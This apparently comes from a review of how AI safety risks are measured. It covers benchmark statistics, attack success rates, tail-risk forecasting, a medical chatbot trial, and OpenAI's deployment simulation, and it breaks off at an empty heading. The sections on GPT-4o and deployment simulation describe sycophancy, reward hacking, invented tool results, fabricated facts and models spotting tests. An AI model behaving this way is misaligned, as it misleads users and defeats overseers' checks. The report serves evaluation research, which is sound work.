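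Kaur compares each failure rate with half that rate, because safety reports often claim a reduction of that size. For n prompts, the probability of seeing no failures at rate p, divided by the probability at rate p/2, is ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to fail 1% or 0.5% of the time. The probability of no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts is 0.5% at the higher rate and 7.4% at the lower one. The ratio is 0.07, so after a clean result the probability they assign to the 1% rate should fall from 50% to 7%. If the choice is instead between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the probabilities of a clean result are 94.9% and 97.4%, which are so close that the result provides very little evidence about which rate is correct.

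| Higher rate, compared with half that rate | Belief in the higher rate after 520 clean prompts, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49.3% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49.9% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

A few hundred prompts are enough to detect common harms. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a test of 299 prompts has at least a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Kaur uses these figures to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Comparing two models takes many more prompts, about 3,700 per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

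Testing for rare harms soon requires an impractical number of prompts. Kaur assumes that a developer could reasonably run at most 100,000, and the largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100. Even finding no failures in 100,000 prompts would halve the odds only if the higher rate were above 1.4 in 100,000. For rates below that, Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence.

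Halving the odds is an arbitrary standard, so nothing changes suddenly at 1.4 in 100,000. A regulator who considered an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and began with even odds, would want the odds to fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts for a failure rate of 1 in 100 and about 92,000 for 1 in 10,000. The choice to compare each rate with half that rate matters less. Comparing it with a model that never fails would only lower the limit for 100,000 prompts from 1.4 to 0.7 in 100,000.

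At low rates, a single failure is much more informative than a clean result. If the true rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000, one failure in 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. A reproducible failure also shows that the model can produce the harmful output, which no number of refusals could disprove. Kaur adds that at a rate of 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. A model with that rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure would also suggest that the true rate is lower.

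### The limits of attack success rates

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. A test's quality depends on how much more often the attack works on unsafe models than on safe ones, so a high rate alone doesn't show that the test is good.

Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a selective attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, so a 50% probability drops to 10%. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to distinguish equally well between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. Now suppose an indiscriminate attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. If it fails, the probability that the model is unsafe drops only from 50% to 40%, and even five independent failures would be weaker evidence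 than one failure of the selective attack. An attack that worked on just half of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones would be more informative than the indiscriminate attack, because its failure would lower the probability from 50% to 36%.

Testers need both percentages to use this method. They can measure the first on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says laboratories often build such models, though they almost never publish the resulting rate. The second is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Both figures may also mislead if the new model recognises that it is being tested.

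Success rates from different studies are often not comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported success on 89% of prompts for a new attack and 31% for an older one. Huang's team drew one answer per prompt for the older attack but 392 for the new one, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also asked an older Llama model another study's "harmful" questions 50 times each, using very random sampling and no attack, and got at least one success on 83% of them. Some of the questions were not harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

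Grading errors can also make equally harmful models look different. The expected success rate is the true rate times the share of harmful answers the grader catches, plus the rate of harmless answers times the share of those it wrongly flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. It catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second model, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%.

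False alarms of this kind seem to be common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic graders with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy was often close to chance on answers from varied models and attacks. People labelled only answers that another automatic grader had flagged, so the study is much better evidence of false alarms than of missed harm. False alarms can make an attack look far more successful than it is, but they cannot make a test with real failures appear to have none.

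### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A test that draws one answer per prompt usually can't distinguish a prompt that would cause harm once in 100 tries from one that never would. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests, but when they drew 10,000 random answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. The exact figures depend heavily on the grader, because with 10,000 draws, one that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

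Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these hidden differences to forecast failures that a test is too small to reveal. They gave each query an elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and studied how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is 10^-6 and the highest is 10^-4. Going from the top 1 in 100 queries to the top 1 in 1,000 therefore shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further factor of ten does the same, the highest probability would be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and about 1.7% among 100,000, compared with 0.01% in the test.

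Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then fit the line ln S = aψ + b to the ten highest scores, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ. Setting S to 1/n gives a forecast for the worst of n queries, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions but not all.

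Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. In 34% of cases the forecast was too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. To save computing, the researchers mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is only a rough guide to the probability that it would give any useful instructions.

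The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test queries from past conversations or a small trial release, but admit that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new purposes for it. They also did not test the method on more than a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase.

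### Later tests of the forecasts

Angell and colleagues estimated the elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than drawing answers from the original model would take. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer gets a weight of one thousandth.

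They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could greatly affect the risk of a harmful answer. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance after another model rephrased it. The researchers used 30% of 7,725 rephrased requests to accurately predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and both contained versions of the same 309 requests.

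The method of Jones and colleagues did worse in a harder test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic in the moderation data of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models, by a factor of 5 to 246 at the number of prompts where each model's forecast did worst. They based these forecasts on only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used. When they used 5,000 prompts and several other measures, such as the length or toxicity of a reply, the forecasts were more often too high.

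Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the most dangerous errors to rare kinds of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusually effective trick, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none, and the line will describe only ordinary prompts. A deployment with a million prompts would contain about 100. If the test includes no such prompts, no formula can estimate the risk they pose unless the model's behaviour on common prompts happens to reveal it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst scores follow the line. This improved the forecasts in most of their experiments, but after some early runs the models could no longer give usable replies.

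Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) note in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that none of these forecasts comes with a mathematical guarantee. Their own method does, but it covers only one prompt at a time. It searches the possible answers for harmful ones and adds up their exact probabilities, so the total can never exceed the true risk, even if the search misses many harmful answers. The method can prove a minimum risk for a prompt even when ordinary sampling has found no failures, but a low total does not show that the prompt is safe.

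## Medical chatbots: from exam questions to members of the public

AdvBench and SWE-bench grade what a model produces. But when someone asks a chatbot about a bad headache, the outcome also depends on the person, who has to mention the right symptoms, understand the reply and act on it. Models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and about one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people benefit from the models' medical knowledge when they ask for help. Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

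### A trial with 1,298 people

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the groups to resemble the national population. They preregistered the trial, publishing their design and planned analysis before collecting data, so they could not choose the most striking comparison afterwards.

Each participant imagined being the patient in two written scenarios out of a set of ten. In one of the ten, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The underlying conditions ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. Each scenario included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

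Participants then chose which service they needed: care at home, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right choice. Participants also named the medical conditions that had led to their choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions, and a participant who named any listed condition got credit.

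The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, a test they added after preregistration.

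| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

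The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and it named one in somewhat under half of its answers. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of service. Overall, participants chose the right service 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The gap between the models and their users is widest for naming conditions, but the scoring may exaggerate it. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, so longer lists were more likely to score, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap is much smaller for the choice of service, which does not have this scoring problem, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

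### Where the information was lost

The table shows that the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when working alone, but only about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Participants then left many of these correct suggestions out of their final answers.

The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added symptoms later. One participant whose scenario described gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully say.

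The models also made mistakes of their own. One gave part of an American phone number and then recommended calling the Australian emergency line. In another case, two people described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. It recommended that one lie down in a dark room and that the other seek emergency care. Only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about.

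The second loss occurred when participants chose among the suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people chose only slightly better than they would have at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. These differences between models are small.

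A satisfaction survey would probably have missed these problems. People who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group on either question, yet they were more likely to say they would recommend such models to friends and family for medical use.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed it

In an exam question, someone has already selected and described the patient's symptoms. To see whether exam scores predicted the trial's results, Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They compared each model's score on a condition with its users' results in the matching scenario, once for each of the two outcomes. The model's score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users were right.

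The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so they were a poor guide to how the models and conditions would rank. A correct ranking could have been useful even if every score was too high. The lack of correlation may be partly due to noise, since there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain.

Benchmark questions written in the style of ordinary users may still underrepresent common health needs. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined the queries in benchmarks for consumer health chatbots and found that only 5.5% were about managing chronic disease, which accounts for 39% of visits to doctors' offices. Only 5.2% involved laboratory results, which patients increasingly bring to chatbots.

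Simulated patients seem closer to real use than exam questions do, because they hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models, with instructions to use plain language and no medical knowledge. These simulated patients did much better than people did, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right service 57.3% of the time.

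The simulated results also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. For choosing the right service, a ten-point rise in simulated scores went with a rise of only two to three points in human scores, compared with ten if the two had matched perfectly. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right service either every time or never, while human participants varied much more. A single model playing every patient tends to describe a scenario in much the same way each time, whereas people forget different things.

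### The 300,000 medical conversations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 "real interactions". This is probably *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, which covers about 307,000 calls to a telephone agent built by Hippocratic AI. If so, the word "real" is misleading, because the callers were 6,234 licensed clinicians, nearly all of them nurses.

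In the company's earlier tests, described in *Polaris* (2024), clinicians received a patient's background and played that patient on the phone. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) also describes such calls as simulation, which the company uses to find faults before patients speak to the agent.

The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the first version to 99.38% in the fourth. The share that might cause minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.07%, and the reported rate of severe concerns fell to 0.00%. Because of rounding, that last figure could still mean almost one in 20,000. A test this large can detect errors that a trial of 1,298 people would probably miss, and the company used the errors it found to improve the agent.

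But a nurse playing a patient knows which symptoms matter and recognises bad advice, so the test leaves out much of what went wrong in the trial by Bean and colleagues. The agent also handles patient education, follow-up calls and administration, not diagnosis. Its error rates therefore cannot be applied to a chatbot that people consult about a new symptom.

### Systems that question the patient

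The strongest evidence on the other side comes from systems that ask for the information they need. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

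MAI-DxO has a language model play several doctors, who ask questions, order tests and challenge one another's conclusions. It starts with a short description of the case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft's paper on an earlier version, describes a second model, called the gatekeeper, that holds the full record and reveals a finding only when asked. This setup is a much harder test than an exam question, and it covers one skill the chatbots in the trial often lacked, the ability to find out what the user has not mentioned.

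Most of the accuracy came from the underlying models. According to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*, GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the journal cases with just a short prompt. Adding MAI-DxO raised this by about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of tests. The newer GPT-5.5 improved from 72% to almost 87% with MAI-DxO. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 reached about 85% with or without MAI-DxO. The comparison did not include the specialists who would normally handle such difficult cases.

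The study involved no patients. The gatekeeper answers from notes that clinicians wrote, and Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* points out that the gatekeeper may make up an answer when the record contains none. All the emergency cases came from people a hospital later admitted, so the set leaves out everyone doctors sent home. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records, they corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. The system's diagnosis went to a grader, so the study cannot show whether a patient would have understood or acted on it.

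Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used records from an emergency department in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors at several points between a patient's arrival and admission. These were real cases, but the patients did not talk to the model.

Google and researchers from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE with real patients. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, patients who had booked a primary care appointment first wrote to AMIE about their problem from home. Of 114 people who enrolled between April and November 2025, 98 completed both the chat and the appointment. The final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases and among its first seven in 90%. In at least 44 cases the doctor had read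 AMIE's report before the appointment, which may have increased these percentages.

A physician watched every conversation and could stop it if the patient was at risk. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that no physician had to stop one, but that the supervisors noted one made-up statement and stepped in to clarify something in five conversations. By the 3/n rule, no stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. One clinician also judged a conversation somewhat harmful because AMIE's mention of lymphoma might have frightened the patient.

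AMIE's results show that real patients can give a chatbot enough information for a useful list of possible diagnoses. But the patients had already decided to see a doctor, and the clinic had screened out emergencies, so the study did not test the decision that participants in the British trial often got wrong. The study also had no comparison group without AMIE, so it cannot show whether patients fared better for using the chatbot.

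### Newer models

GPT-4o and the other two models in the trial are now more than two years old, and the participants used them in 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too. The results for MAI-DxO and AMIE suggest that current models can recover much of the information users leave out, at least when developers set them up to ask for it. The trial's percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how people would do with a chatbot today.

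There is less reason to think that people have become better at judging the replies. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as patients might ask them. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, whereas the laypeople rated all three chatbots favourably and about the same. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. The lay sample was very small, with an average age of about 25, but the finding fits the trial, in which participants could hardly tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

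The safety ratings by Kempermann and colleagues covered newer models such as GPT-5. Ratings for health advice fell by about a point even when the user was only moderately vulnerable, while ratings for financial advice hardly changed. The drop for health advice also suggests that better models have not removed the problem.

Newer systems have also done less well when people play the patients. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes 120 simulated video consultations in which ten doctors acted as patients. Experienced physicians outperformed Google's system, especially at spotting critical warning signs. Because the actors were doctors, the consultations test the system's questioning better than its ability to cope with a confused patient.

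### What it takes to test people and models together

Such a trial need not be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, which comes to about £2,900 for the 1,298 people in the analysis. They also needed seven doctors to write and check the scenarios, software to run the chats, and ethical approval. They had to replace 98 participants after a technical fault stopped the models from replying.

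With 600 answers per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points in how often people choose the right service. To have the same chance of detecting a two-point difference, it would need about 9,600 answers per group. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that one of the chatbots helped people slightly with this choice. Studies of whether models help people with dangerous biology also need much larger samples to detect small differences, and their participants are much harder to recruit.

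Data collection took less than eight weeks, from August to October 2024, so a developer could fit it in before a major release. The preprint did not appear until April 2025, and the journal version until February 2026. A developer that waits for academics to run such trials will usually get results for a model it has already replaced.

The participants should resemble the people who will use the product. Nurses and doctors know too much, and an online panel leaves out people who rarely use the internet or do not speak English. AMIE's testers admitted only English-speaking adults who were already patients of the clinic and could use its online service, and they excluded people with known pregnancies or psychiatric complaints. Participants asked to imagine an illness do not feel its pain or the fear that comes with it, and they cannot check a symptom on their own body. Bean and colleagues recommend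 starting with written scenarios, which put nobody at risk, and moving to more realistic conditions once a model does well on them. Testing with real patients is much more demanding, since a physician had to watch every conversation with AMIE.

Researchers running a new trial would also have to decide what the control group may use. In 2024, few search engines put AI-written summaries above their results. People told to search as they normally would might now read a model's answer first, in which case the trial would be comparing one AI system with another.

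## A withdrawn ChatGPT update, and forecasts made from past conversations

The participants in the British medical trial only imagined being ill. A company with a popular chatbot can test a new version on users with real questions, as OpenAI did in April 2025 before it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI then released it to everyone, but withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

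### The GPT-4o update

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

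OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the update clearly had a problem. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The results were good. Experienced staff also talked to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

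None of the release checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. The company therefore had to weigh good test results against the vague unease of a few experts. It released the update because of the test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and their patterns of use. If training teaches a model to win approval, a test that measures approval will show an improvement whether or not the advice is good. Users' approval was also a poor guide to results in the medical trial.

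OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the part of training that kept sycophancy in check. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results were good, and in some cases to try new versions on volunteers first. Testing for sycophancy should help catch the same fault again, but it won't catch faults nobody has thought to test for.

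### A warmer tone and more errors

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode does not show what a friendlier manner does by itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of warmth separately in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the experiment on warmth cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

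The warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions, which covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the set. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The study's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average for plain questions.

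The gap widened when the researchers made the questions more personal. The warm models made 11.9 points more errors than the originals when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points more when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

The warm models still did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also refused about as many of the harmful requests in AdvBench. The one exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

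Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the new data contains, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, which makes warmth the likely cause. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

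Benchmarks can detect sycophancy, since the medical questions that revealed the change came from one, MedQA. Adding a sentence about the user's feelings to existing questions is a simple way to make such a test more sensitive.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Ibrahim and colleagues note that commercial developers may train their models in more sophisticated ways, and that the experiment may overstate the risk if people rarely combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question in one message. A company can measure how common such messages are from its records of past conversations, but not from a benchmark.

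### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI has such records for ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used them to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, a method they call deployment simulation.

The researchers start with a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying information. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discard the rest. For example, suppose a user described a dispute with a landlord to GPT-5.2, and the sampled message was their third, which asked whether they could stop paying rent. The researchers would keep all three of the user's messages and GPT-5.2's first two replies, but not its answer about rent.

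The new model then writes that answer, under conditions as close as possible to the real product's. Because the messages come from ordinary traffic, nobody has to guess what people will ask or how they will phrase it.

Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any important ones and fix the instructions for a grader, another model that decides whether a reply shows a particular fault. The forecast is the share of replies with that fault. If the grader finds harassment in 37 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 37 per 100,000.

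If the company releases the model, the researchers apply the same grader to its real conversations. They check whether any new fault has appeared, whether each known fault became more or less common as predicted, and how close the forecast rates were to the actual ones. This last step is unusual for a safety test. A forecast of 37 per 100,000 can be checked against real use, but a score of 95% on a set of difficult prompts can't, because it doesn't predict how often faults will occur in use.

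Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 sorted conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, 5.1% of the replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations.

### Forecasts for three releases

Williams and colleagues tried the method on the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, 11 involved harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as inventing search results.

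They made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the outcomes were known. For GPT-5.4, they registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The revised forecasts are therefore a fair test of the method, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide whether to release GPT-5.4.

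The table gives some of the better and worse forecasts for GPT-5.4. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
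| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Deployment simulation's best result was in predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's existing method, which uses difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They limited the comparison to nine kinds of harmful content because the existing method covers only those. Across the three releases, the rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the difficult prompts.

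Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one model with frozen forecasts. Forecasts from deployment simulation were correct for all four, and those from the difficult prompts for two. When smaller changes are included, deployment simulation has 20 correct out of 27 and the difficult prompts have 16, a much less impressive lead.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts on that topic, so the test predicted no change. In real use, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6.

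The forecast rates also followed the actual ones closely, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 60 combinations of fault and model. This was measured on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

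However, a high correlation is easy to get here because some faults are a hundred times as common as others, and these differences tend to persist from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome, while using the previous model's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

### No overall gain over assuming no change

The researchers had registered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would predict better than assuming every fault would remain as common as it was with the previous model. The results did not support the hypothesis. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

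The score is the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed outcome. If the forecast rate is p and the actual share of faulty replies is q, the penalty per reply is −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]. Common faults count for more because errors about them involve more replies. For GPT-5.4, three faults largely decided the result. The simulation gained a great deal on invented tool results, lost about as much on fabricated facts and lost more on calculator hacking, while gains and losses on the other 17 faults nearly cancelled out. Because the result depends on so few faults, the test is weak evidence that the methods are equally good and no evidence that simulation is better.

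Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the faults that matter most, those whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It beat the assumption of no change in 8 of these 11 cases, compared with 3 of the other 9. But an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on faults that changed and well on those that didn't, and nobody knows before release which faults will change. A developer willing to investigate some false alarms could still use the simulation as a warning of large changes.

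The simulation's rate estimates were closer to the actual rates than those from difficult prompts for six of the nine kinds of content, and its average score was better (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this result as a confirmed prediction, because they had already seen the outcomes when they found and corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were.

Of the 11 forecasts for GPT-5.4 that involved harmful content or sensitive conversations, eight were too low, which is the dangerous direction. They include the forecasts for the two behaviours closest to the GPT-4o problem. Encouraging emotional reliance was three times as common as forecast, and reinforcing delusional or paranoid beliefs was 1.7 times as common. The list had no category for ordinary flattery, so a repeat of the GPT-4o problem would have shown up only if the automated audit had treated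 flattery as a new kind of misbehaviour.

### Calculator hacking

The audit for new faults has had one success, finding the same fault that had the worst forecast. GPT-5.1 had picked up a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means finding a way to score well in training without doing what the developers intended.

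No one had thought to test for calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that release, the automated audit found the behavior in the replayed conversations, so OpenAI would have had a warning. This is encouraging because the new model could show the behavior even if it was absent from the original conversations. But this is only one example, and the fault was a fairly common one.

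For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers had set a threshold of about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit would detect any new fault that occurred at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000. The audit's single success, with calculator hacking, does not establish that it is that reliable.

The forecast rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so anyone relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it more than tripled. The researchers write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

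### Finding the source of the errors

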